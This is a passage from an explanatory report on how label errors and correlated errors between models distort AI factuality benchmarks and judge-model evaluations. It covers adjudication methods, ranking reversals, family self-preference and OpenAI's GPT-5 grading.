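The SummEval figures are estimates, because the adjudicators judged only 100 of the roughly 240 disputed summaries and the researchers assumed the rest would turn out the same way. In both datasets, the researchers kept the original label wherever both models agreed with it.

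With two models, correcting a label can lower one model's agreement with the dataset if only the other model's label differed from the original. On QAGS-C, GPT-5 Mini matched the corrected labels on 16 summaries where it had not matched the originals, and stopped matching on 6. It had labeled those six faithful, as the dataset had, but Gemini had labeled them unfaithful and the adjudicators decided that Gemini was right.

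The adjudicators agreed with the models more often when the models reported an error. The published percentages imply that they agreed in 43 of 44 cases where both models found an unsupported statement in a summary labeled faithful in the dataset, and in 27 of 40 where both models labeled a summary faithful and the dataset label was unfaithful. The explanations could have caused this difference by persuading the adjudicators, since a model that reports an error can highlight specific words and give a reason, while a model that finds none has little to show. The difference could also have arisen because the original annotators overlooked many errors. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have influenced the adjudicators, but they can't say by how much without a group who judged the same summaries blind.

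Their method for breaking ties is harder to defend. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the final label was decided by a majority vote among the adjudicators, the dataset and the two models, with one vote each. So when both models opposed the dataset and the adjudicators were split, the models' label always won. The FDA guidance warns against this too, because a test's result shouldn't count towards deciding whether that result was correct.

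*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also showed adjudicators the model's reasoning. The researchers used language models to find doubtful labels in fact-checking datasets and kept only the cases where the reasoning passed a check by other models. Five of the paper's authors then decided whether that reasoning was correct. Showing adjudicators the reasoning saves time, but it draws their attention to the model's argument and makes it easy to miss a reason that the argument leaves out.

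### A blinded comparison

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) combined the verdicts of four language models on 640 examples from four datasets, most of which test whether a text is faithful to a source. Two of the researchers then judged the examples where the combined verdict differed from the original human label. They saw these examples in random order, with both labels hidden, and discussed the ones on which they disagreed. They sided with the models on about 46% of the disputed examples and concluded that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

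That is much less favourable to the models than the 83% of cases in which Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators sided with two models against the dataset. The difference can't be attributed to blinding alone, because Nahum and colleagues also used older, weaker models and other datasets. The models' confidence mattered as well. When they were more than 95% confident in a label that contradicted the original, the original was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

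The blinded adjudicators gave the same label to only 76% of the disputed examples before discussing them. In most cases where a label changed afterwards, one adjudicator had noticed an inconsistency that the other had missed. One careful person is evidently not reliable enough to judge examples like these.

With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, but the accuracy of DeBERTa, a smaller model trained on examples from the same datasets, fell from 76% to 73%. DeBERTa's accuracy could fall because the adjudicators rechecked only labels that the language models disagreed with. Part of the drop may reflect real errors, since DeBERTa had probably learned some of the mistakes in the original labels. But the adjudicators never rechecked the labels that DeBERTa disagreed with and the language models accepted.

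Agreement among several models doesn't guarantee that they are right either. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity benchmark questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer but the answer key gave a different one. In a checked set of about 1,000 such questions, the key was wrong in 24% and right in 65%. The rest were uncertain, or both answers were wrong. Replacing the key's answers with the models' shared answers would have introduced far more errors than it removed.

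### Checking the agreed labels

The FDA's remedy is to adjudicate at least some of the agreed cases as well, using the best available method. Similarly, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of how different systems answer each question to flag suspicious labels, but also checked questions it had not flagged. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. The 3% roughly indicates how many problems remain after the flagged items are corrected.

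Agreement can be much weaker evidence that a factuality label is correct than that 3% suggests. Nahum and colleagues also had 400 of their examples labeled by three crowdworkers each. In 38% of the cases where all three called a text consistent with its source, both the original label and the corrected one were "inconsistent".

Rechecking a small sample of agreed labels can reveal a serious problem, but it can't rule out a moderate one. If Mitchell and colleagues had rechecked 30 of the 61 agreed answers and found no mistakes, up to about 10% of the agreed labels could still plausibly have been wrong. That alone would leave GPT-4's accuracy uncertain by six percentage points.

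## How label errors limit what a benchmark can show

Adjudication corrects some label errors, but others remain in every large benchmark. How much they distort a score depends on how many there are and whether the evaluated system makes the same mistakes. The simplest case is a benchmark that tests fact-checkers on claims labelled true or false.

### Independent errors

Let r be the share of reference labels that are correct, and a the fact-checker's true accuracy. With only two labels, the fact-checker matches the reference label when both are right or both are wrong. If it is no more likely to err on mislabelled claims than on others, its expected score is

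s = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

A flawless fact-checker (a = 1) scores r. Each extra point of true accuracy adds only 2r − 1 points to the score. When 90% of the labels are correct (r = 0.9), fact-checkers with true accuracies of 95% and 85% score 86% and 78%, so a ten-point gap in true accuracy becomes an eight-point gap in score.

| Correct labels | Score of a flawless fact-checker | Score at 95% accuracy | Score at 85% accuracy | Claims needed, relative to perfect labels |
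|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 94.1% | 84.3% | 1.04 times |
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 81.5% | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 78% | 1.6 times |
| 75% | 75% | 72.5% | 67.5% | 4 times |

The last column gives the factor by which the number of claims must grow to detect the same real gap when both fact-checkers label the same claims. It is roughly 1/(2r − 1)².

Independent label errors therefore make the differences between fact-checkers look smaller but don't change their order, as long as more than half of the labels are correct and the test is large enough. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) demonstrates this on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of general and specialist knowledge, using a simulated annotator that gives the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. Scoring models against this annotator's labels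 barely changed their ranking.

### Errors on the same claims

Annotators and fact-checkers rarely make independent errors, because some claims are harder than others. Suppose an annotator and a fact-checker are each right on 60% of the hardest fifth of the claims and on 97.5% of the rest, so both are 90% accurate overall. If their errors were independent across all claims, the fact-checker would score 82% against the annotator's labels. If their errors are independent only within each group, it scores 86.5%, because both make most of their mistakes on the hard claims.

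Without any assumption about independence, the score can lie anywhere in this range:

|a + r − 1| ≤ s ≤ 1 − |a − r|

With 90% of the labels correct, a fact-checker that is 95% accurate can score anything from 85% to 95%, and one that is 85% accurate can score from 75% to 95%. The less accurate fact-checker can therefore score ten points higher. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong. The better fact-checker makes 5 mistakes, all on correctly labelled claims, so it differs from the labels on 15 claims and scores 85%. The worse one makes 15 mistakes, but 10 of them match the label errors, so it differs on only 5 claims and scores 95%. A fact-checker that copies the annotator scores 100%, however many of the labels are wrong.

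Whether a score is too high or too low depends on the share of label errors that the fact-checker repeats. If this share is c, then

a = s + (1 − r)(1 − 2c)

A fact-checker's true accuracy is higher than its score if it repeats fewer than half of the label errors, and lower if it repeats more than half. This equation doesn't assume independence. Label errors can also hide a small lead. If 90% of the labels are correct, a fact-checker that is two points more accurate than another gets the same score when it repeats 20% of the label errors and the other repeats 30%.

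Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) reanalysed a study in which a rapid COVID-19 test missed 15.4% of the infections that a PCR test detected. But PCR also misses infections. If it misses 10% of them and gives no false positives, the rapid test's true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%. The rapid test was seldom positive when PCR was negative, so it must also have missed most of the infections that PCR missed. The comparison with PCR did not count these shared errors, so it made the rapid test look better than it was.

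### A lead that label errors reversed

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a cheap model that returns a verdict without an explanation, with the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra. In one task, the models decided whether supplied evidence supported answers from HaluEval, a public dataset. In a subset of 240 answers, a team member judged every answer on which at least one model differed from the label, without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts.

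| Model | Accuracy with the supplied labels | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 87.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% | 98.3% |

JEV was ahead of GPT-6 by two answers with the supplied labels, but GPT-6 was ahead by six after the labels were corrected. Both models had differed from the supplied label on 26 answers, and the evidence did not support the label in 24 of these.

The published counts imply that between 28 and 32 of the 240 labels were wrong and that JEV repeated exactly four more of these errors than GPT-6. A model gains a point it should have lost when it repeats a label error, and loses a point it deserved when it doesn't. The four extra errors therefore shifted the gap by eight answers, putting JEV two ahead of GPT-6 when it should have been six behind.

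Like any adjudication that covers only disagreements, this check is biased in the models' favor, so both corrected scores are probably too high. The gap between them doesn't depend on the unchecked answers, because both models gave the same verdict on those and correcting a label would lower both scores equally. The reversal was partly due to chance in a small sample, since GPT-6 led by 1.1 points on the supplied labels for all 3,000 HaluEval answers, but that is still less than half the 2.5-point lead found after correction.

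### What agreement with people reveals about the labels

To use any of these formulas, a developer needs r, the accuracy of the labels. What developers usually publish is g, the share of claims on which the annotator agrees with people. If people are right with probability h and the two make errors independently, the first formula applies again with people in the place of the fact-checker. Solving it for r gives

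r = (g + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

Without independence, r lies between |g + h − 1| and 1 − |g − h|. For an agreement of 75%, the figure OpenAI published for its GPT-5 grader, the results are:

| Accuracy of the people | Annotator's accuracy if errors are independent | Possible range without independence |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 50–100% |
| 80% | 92% | 55–95% |
| 85% | 86% | 60–90% |
| 95% | 78% | 70–80% |
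| 100% | 75% | 75% |

Agreement with human labels helps show how accurate a model's labels are only if human accuracy is also known. Even then, the range of possible accuracies is wide unless the humans are very accurate. If humans are right on 85% of claims and the model agrees with them on 75%, the model's labels could be only 60% accurate.

Developers seldom know how accurate their human annotators are. They can estimate it from how often two people agree, if they assume that both are equally accurate and err independently. If two people agree on a share k of claims, then

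h = (1 + √(2k − 1)) / 2

Two of the checks described earlier show how much this matters. Gpt-5-nano and gpt-5.6-luna (on English claims) agreed with individual people almost equally often, about 77% and 76% of the time. But the two people who checked gpt-5-nano agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time. Those who checked gpt-5.6-luna agreed 88% of the time, which implies about 94%. The formula for r then gives about 89% for gpt-5-nano and 79% for gpt-5.6-luna.

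These estimates are rough because both samples were small and dividing by 2h − 1 magnifies any error in the measured agreement. The estimates also fail if the two people tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes raise their agreement and make them look more accurate than they are. If the model shares those mistakes, its estimated accuracy can also be too high.

Human errors distort sensitivity even more when false claims are rare. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that sensitivity measured against human labels reflects agreement with the annotator rather than with the truth. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and people mislabel 10% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. They would label 180 claims false, but only 90 of those would actually be false. A flawless annotator model would agree with only half of their "false" labels, so its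 measured sensitivity would be 50%. A developer who knows the human error rates can correct for this, but only by assuming that the model's errors are independent of people's, both among the true claims and among the false ones.

### Scoring models that write answers

When a benchmark measures how often a model's own claims are true, the annotator's errors can cancel out. The measured share of true claims is too high by the share of all claims wrongly labelled true minus the share wrongly labelled false. Dorner and colleagues call this difference the judge bias.

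If labels have an accuracy of r, they can bias a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction, with the largest bias when all the errors go one way. For example, an annotator that is 90% accurate on each of two models might make errors only by passing false claims from the first and rejecting true claims from the second. The first model's score would then be ten points too high and the second's ten points too low. Accuracy of 90% therefore guarantees the right order only for models that differ by more than 20 points, or in general by more than 2(1 − r).

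Leading models often differ by only a few points. If two models score two points apart, their order is certain only if the labels are more than 99% accurate for both. None of the agreement figures from the human checks described earlier comes close to establishing that level of accuracy.

This worst case requires the annotator to err in opposite directions on two models. The upward bias is also limited when a model makes few errors. If only 5% of a model's claims are false, an annotator can raise the model's score by at most five points. If the annotator mislabels 10% of the claims, at least half of those mistakes must be rejections of true claims, so the score can't be too high.

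Dorner and colleagues note that a bias that is the same for every model leaves the ranking intact. A weaker condition is also enough: if the annotator's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model and add up to more than 1, the ranking is right even though the bias varies. With Factcheck-GPT's error rates, a model with 28% false claims would look 15 points worse than it is and a model with 5% false claims would look 27 points worse, but the second would still rank higher. The real gap of 23 points would shrink to about 12, because it is multiplied by Youden's J, here 0.51.

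Label errors can reverse the ranking of two models if the annotator's sensitivity or specificity differs even slightly between them. Suppose 10% of one model's claims are false and 12% of another's, and the annotator correctly labels 90% of the false claims from both. If the first model writes about more obscure subjects, a search may fail to confirm more of its true claims, so the annotator's specificity might be 0.95 for the first model and 0.98 for the second. The annotator then labels 13.5% of the first model's claims false and 12.6% of the second's, so the first model ranks lower even though a smaller share of its claims are false.

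Such differences do occur. One FActScore estimator, for example, was almost exact for PerplexityAI but scored ChatGPT far too high. A developer who validates an annotator on one model's answers therefore can't assume its bias will be the same for the next model.

If the developer has only minimum values for sensitivity and specificity, the result is a range. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, derive it for a label with two values. If an annotator labels a share w of claims false, the true share of false claims lies between

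(w + specificity − 1) / specificity and w / sensitivity

If an annotator with a sensitivity of at least 0.80 and a specificity of at least 0.90 labels 20% of a model's claims false, the model's real error rate is between 11% and 25%. When the ranges for two models overlap, either model could have the lower error rate.

Asking more models for labels does not remove the need for these outside figures. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that if no limit is placed on how the models' errors depend on each other, their labels alone are compatible with every error rate from 0% to 100%. The same labels could come from models whose answers have nothing to do with the truth. Nobody believes this of current models, but ruling it out requires comparing their labels with something other than more model labels.

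### When a weaker model writes the answer key

Dorner and colleagues also prove that an annotator can rank systems better than itself in exactly the wrong order. They consider questions with two possible answers, where one model's answers serve as the answer key. Every evaluated system is right wherever that model is right, and also on some questions the model gets wrong.

The proof has two steps. Where the annotator is right, every system agrees with it and scores a point. Where the annotator is wrong, a system scores a point only if it is wrong too. A system's score is therefore r + (1 − a), and each improvement lowers it. With an annotator that is 84% accurate, the scores are:

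| True accuracy of the system | Measured score |
|---|---|
| 88% | 96% |
| 92% | 92% |
| 96% | 88% |
| 100% | 84% |

These scores are the highest in the general range because each system errs only on questions that the annotator also gets wrong.

A complete reversal needs this strict pattern, but rankings can fail under weaker conditions. If exactly half of each system's errors fall on mislabelled questions, every system scores r, and the benchmark can't distinguish them. If the share is more than half and the same for every system, better systems score worse. With independent errors and an 84% accurate annotator, the share would be only 16%, so either result requires the systems' errors to overlap with the annotator's far more than they would by chance.

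Dorner and colleagues argue that the pattern is realistic because earlier studies found that a better classifier is right on most of the items a weaker one gets right. Overlap may also be greater when the annotator and the system come from the same model family. But modern systems often differ in which facts they get right, and a system that corrects some of the annotator's mistakes usually makes a few new ones.

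Dorner and colleagues' MMLU illustration has an artificial part and a more realistic one. In the first, they used answers from GPT-4, which is 84% accurate on the exam, as the key for grading Claude Sonnet and several invented systems. They made the invented systems by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers, so the true order was certain. GPT-4's labels badly distorted that order. In the second, they used answers from Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate, as the key for the ten best models on a public leaderboard. The ranking changed a lot but was not fully reversed.

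The contrast with the simulated annotator is striking, since random errors at 60% accuracy did less damage to the ranking than GPT-4's errors at 84%. For ranking, it can matter more which answers an annotator gets wrong than how many. (Dorner and colleagues also prove that an annotator no more accurate than the evaluated model can at best halve the number of human labels needed for an unbiased score.)

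Rankings are weak evidence about the kind of errors an annotator makes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judge models with human votes on which of two chatbot answers was better, a question of preference rather than factuality. The judges' agreement with the human votes was low, with a median kappa of 0.22. Yet the judges' majority vote ranked nine chatbots fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78, meaning that about 4 of the 36 pairs were in a different order from the human ranking. Either purely random or systematic errors could have produced each judge's ranking, and nine systems were too few to tell which.

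### Label ceilings

Some recent papers estimate how accurate their benchmark's labels are and treat that figure as a ceiling on scores. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, estimates a ceiling of 97.1% from 197 recordings that one listener checked. It warns that a score much above this would mean agreeing with the labeller's errors. The best model scored 86.13%. If the model's errors are independent of the labeller's, its true accuracy is about 88%, so label errors explain little of the gap between its score and 100%.

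"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word for r, the share of labels that are correct, because a system can score above it. A flawless system scores r, apart from sampling error, so a higher score is evidence that the system gave wrong answers that matched wrong labels. If 97.1% of the labels are correct and a system scores 99%, the system must be wrong on at least 1.9% of the items.

An estimate of label error is harder to interpret when it comes from a second model. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model to sort messages, for example by choosing which department should handle a customer's request. One language model wrote both the messages and the reference labels. A model from another family independently labelled the 1,065 test items, and its labels differed from the reference labels on 37 of them (3.5%). Khan and Misri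 call these 37 reference labels contestable and conclude that a score within 3.5 points of 100% can't be distinguished from a perfect one.

The share of wrong labels could be lower or higher than 3.5%, because the reference label may be right on many of the 37 contested items and both models may be wrong on some of the other 1,028. No person labelled any of the items. The conclusion is sensible if only the contested labels are in doubt, because r and the score of a flawless system could then be anywhere from 96.5% to 100%. Errors shared by both models would lower that range.

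The contested labels had little effect on the score of the model that Khan and Misri trained. The model scored 86.9%, and only about 15 of its 140 mismatches with the reference labels were on contested items. Counting an answer as correct if it matched either labeller raised the score to just 88.0%. But the model differed from the reference on 39.9% of the contested items and 12.2% of the others, so a correction that treats every item alike would be wrong here.

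### Two corrections that point in opposite directions

A developer who knows r can convert a measured score into an estimate of true accuracy, but the result depends on the assumption about shared errors. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, trained a small model to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. They tested it on labels from a larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5. Eleven people made 3,212 judgments of their own and agreed with Nemotron's labels on 97.5% of them. To estimate accuracy against human labels from the measured score s, the paper uses

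a = (2r − 1)s + 1 − r

where r is the 97.5% agreement. Solving this section's first formula for a gives something different:

a = (s − 1 + r) / (2r − 1)

The first correction moves every score towards 50%, and the second moves it away. A measured score of 90% becomes 88.0% with the first and 92.1% with the second.

The two corrections make different independence assumptions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues assume that the small model is equally likely to match Nemotron's label whether that label is right or wrong, so a model that matches 90% of the labels also repeats 90% of the label errors. The second correction assumes that the small model's errors are independent of Nemotron's, so a model that is 92.1% accurate repeats only 7.9% of the label errors.

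The first assumption is probably closer to the truth for this model, because it was trained on about a million of Nemotron's labels. The published scores support this. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the small model matched 99.7% of Nemotron's labels, while people matched 96.9%. If the human judgments were correct and the two samples are comparable, the small model must have repeated at least 90% of Nemotron's errors. The second correction would give it an impossible accuracy of about 103%.

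The human judgments were not always correct, however. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined the 80 disagreements and attributed 19% to a person misreading the answer and 17% to Nemotron misreading it. In another 33%, either judgment was reasonable. The correction therefore estimates agreement with these people, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

A fact-checker not trained on the annotator's labels would probably repeat fewer of the annotator's errors, and the first correction could then lower a score that should rise. The developer can check how many errors the fact-checker repeats by having people recheck a random sample of the labels, including those the fact-checker matched.

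## When the annotator and the evaluated system come from the same model family

The small judge trained on Nemotron's labels seems to have repeated at least 90% of Nemotron's errors. Even without such training, an annotator and an evaluated system can make the same errors if they belong to one model family, meaning models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry. A benchmark that uses such a pair is partly circular, because the same flaw can lead one model to make a false claim and the other to label it true.

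The simplest reason an annotator may overrate a model from its own family is that both have learned the same errors. Two models trained on the same inaccurate web pages may both reproduce a false date. If one writes the date and the other checks it without consulting a source, the annotator will label it "true", even if it does not favor that family's answers.

An annotator can also be biased toward its own family's style. Related models tend to use similar wording and structure, and an annotator may be more likely to accept a doubtful claim when the text resembles its own output.

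Finally, a developer may have trained the evaluated system on the annotator's labels or scores. Such a system learns to produce whatever the annotator accepts, including false claims. This can also happen with models from different developers, if one company trains its model on labels from another company's model.

Good evidence helps against shared errors, and rewording the claims helps against a preference for style. If the system learned from the annotator's labels, the developer needs an annotator that wasn't used in the training.

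### How much shared errors can raise a score

Suppose an annotator mislabels 10% of a set of true-or-false claims and a fact-checker mislabels 15%. The fact-checker's score again depends on how many of the annotator's errors it repeats. Each extra percentage point of error overlap, the share of claims on which both are wrong, raises the score by two points:

| Error overlap | Fact-checker's score | Error consistency |
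|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (independent errors) | 78% | 0 |
| 5% | 85% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.77 |

The fact-checker is right on 85% of the claims in every row. The last column gives error consistency, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. The difference is that its chance level (here 78%) comes from the two models' accuracies. Error consistency is 0 for independent errors and would be 1 if the two models were wrong on exactly the same claims.

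When the evaluated system writes the claims itself, an annotator from the same family misses more of its false claims because the two models share errors. Suppose 10% of the claims from each of two models are false, and the annotator wrongly rejects 3% of the true claims from both. If it catches 90% of the false claims from an unrelated model but only 70% of those from a model in its own family, the measured error rates are 11.7% and 9.7%. The model from the annotator's family appears to make 17% fewer errors, although the two models are equally accurate.

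### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

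An annotator misses an error when it would give the same wrong answer as the evaluated system. Suppose an annotator without search tools would also give wrong answers to half of the questions that the system got wrong. If their wrong answers to those questions match 60% of the time, the annotator accepts 30% of the system's false answers. At the chance rate of 33%, it would accept about 17%.

After controlling for accuracy and other traits, Kim and colleagues found that the match rate for models from the same company was only 2 percentage points higher in the first dataset and 7 in the second. Accuracy mattered more than company in the first dataset, where two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often. Switching to another developer's model may therefore remove less of the overlap than hoped, especially among the strongest models.

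The developer's name can also be a poor guide to which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Some of the matching "errors" among accurate models may be correct answers. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the MMLU answer key, and where the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right answer.

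They also used the most accurate model from each provider as the answer key for the other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Some of the largest overstatements were for models from the judge's own provider.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) used a task closer to fact-checking. Nine judge models marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. They measured similarity with a form of error consistency that also takes account of which wrong answers a model favoured.

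One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accuracy was controlled for, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and score.

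Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but it doesn't require any preference. A judge is likely to mark a wrong answer right if it would have given that answer itself.

Models from different developers can have strongly correlated errors in other tasks too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This is weaker evidence that models share factual errors, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figure comes from separate research, so the questions may not be comparable.

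### Preference for the family's answers

Most studies of self-preference and family preference use quality ratings, in which a judge model scores an answer or picks the better of two. The main difficulty is that a judge may choose its own family's answers because they really are better.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families to 194 prompts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments, and no judge rated its own answers. The gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others can reflect answer quality as well as bias. The gap was 16 points for the Qwen judge, whose family gave the strongest answers overall. The Yi judge, whose family gave the weakest, showed no bias by this measure.

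Awuni and colleagues therefore compared the support each family got from its own judge with the support it got from the other three judges. Support here is the average share of comparisons won, with a tie counted as half:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
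| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Every model family scored higher with its own judge, by an average of 6.7 points (differences were calculated from unrounded figures). Controlling for human preferences between answers did not reduce the effect, though the two human annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

Familiar wording may explain part of the preference. The judges assigned words in same-family answers about twice the probability of words in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this difference, the family effect fell by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity caused the preference, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and more highly rated.

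In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human scores to separate bias from quality. Nine models each answered 596 prompts. Three trained people and the same nine models then scored the 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and correctness. The researchers estimated how much each model added to the scores of its own answers, and to those of models from the same family, beyond what the human scores predicted.

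GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers more severely than those of other models. The self-preference was around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. This is small, but it is about the size of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

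The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more self-preference than usual on correctness, which includes factual accuracy. Shared errors could explain this, since a model that makes a factual mistake when answering is unlikely to detect it when judging. However, the human scores for correctness were noisy (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.31). If GPT-4o's answers were more accurate than the human annotators realised, the method would count some deserved credit as bias.

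*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts with the combined verdict of three models from other developers. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The outside models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, more often than Qwen did, so the gap between Qwen and Llama does not by itself show that Qwen is biased toward its own answers.

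Small models favored their own answers much more than larger ones did. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own answers 41.7 points more often than the outside models chose them, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B version. The outside models matched human choices on 74 of 100 pairs, so their errors could easily account for a difference as small as 2.1 points.

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), using questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival's. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer and had the judge choose again. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, having written the original answer doesn't explain its choice.

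Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, three judges gave their own less truthful answers an average of 29% to 38% of the vote before the control was applied. About 9 to 12 percentage points remained afterward. Some of that remainder may come from errors in the reference verdicts, which other language models produced.

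The 89.6% figure is less reassuring for factuality benchmarks than it sounds. A judge may label a wrong answer "true" no matter which model gave it. This isn't self-preference, but models from the judge's family still benefit if they give that answer more often than other models do.

### True-or-false verdicts

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied yes-or-no verdicts that a program can check. They measured how often each of twelve judges passed an output that had actually failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If we treat a failed output like a false claim, their measure is a ratio of miss rates (1 minus sensitivity).

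When the judges predicted whether code would pass a test, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for the related gpt-oss-120B, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen 3 235B had a ratio of 0.8, so any bias was against its own code. When the judges checked simple instructions, such as not using commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47 and were significantly above 1 for only two judges.

Shared errors seem to explain this contrast better than a general preference for familiar text does. A model can easily find a comma, but if it misunderstood a programming problem when it wrote the code, it will probably misunderstand the problem again when it judges the code.

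The ratio of 20 may partly reflect differences in test difficulty, since GPT-5 presumably failed mainly the hardest tests, while weaker models also failed easy ones. However, Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty. The effect on GPT-5's overall accuracy as a judge was limited, since 97% of its verdicts on code were right.

They found a more practical effect on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria. GPT-5 rated its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of judges from five families did. Self-preference was weaker on criteria about accuracy than on criteria about communication or emergency referrals. On the simple instructions, a five-family panel reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

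The effect sizes from the quality studies probably don't carry over to factuality labels. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they checked one answer at a time, so a 6.7-point preference in paired comparisons does not imply a 6.7-point bias in an error rate. Splitting an answer into reworded claims also removes much of its style. The evidence on shared errors is more relevant, at least for annotators that rely on memory. None of these studies describes giving the judges a search tool, which many factuality annotators now have.

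### OpenAI's grading of GPT-5

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, contains two factuality tests in which a language model graded other OpenAI models. The first used prompts typical of ChatGPT use and the grader that OpenAI compared with people. OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
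| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Gpt-5-thinking did not get its low error rate by saying much less, since its answers had almost as many correct claims as o3's.

A lenient grader is unlikely to explain the whole gap between gpt-5-thinking (4.5%) and o3 (12.7%). If both models made errors at the same rate and the grader never rejected a true claim, it would have to catch gpt-5-thinking's errors only 35% as often as o3's to produce these figures, for example 28% of them versus 80%. If it also rejected some true claims, equally often for both models, the difference in detection rates would have to be even larger. Such a large difference seems unlikely, even though gpt-5-thinking's remaining errors may well be subtler.

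The absolute rates are less certain, and the grader's 75% agreement with people does little to support them. The grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims as incorrect, so in a random sample of the models' claims, it could be alone in finding an error in at most 12.9%. People alone would then have to find errors in at least another 12.1% to account for the 25% disagreement. That fits poorly with OpenAI's conclusion that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than people did. The sample may have contained more disputed claims than usual, or disagreements about how serious an error was may also have counted. In either case, 75% is probably not the rate of agreement on ordinary claims.

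The second test used public prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, a set of questions asking for detailed answers about specific things or broad concepts. The annotator, o3, listed the relevant claims in each answer and, in separate runs, checked them on the web. The evaluated systems were o3, o4-mini and three GPT-5 models. Gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not the evaluated models could browse.

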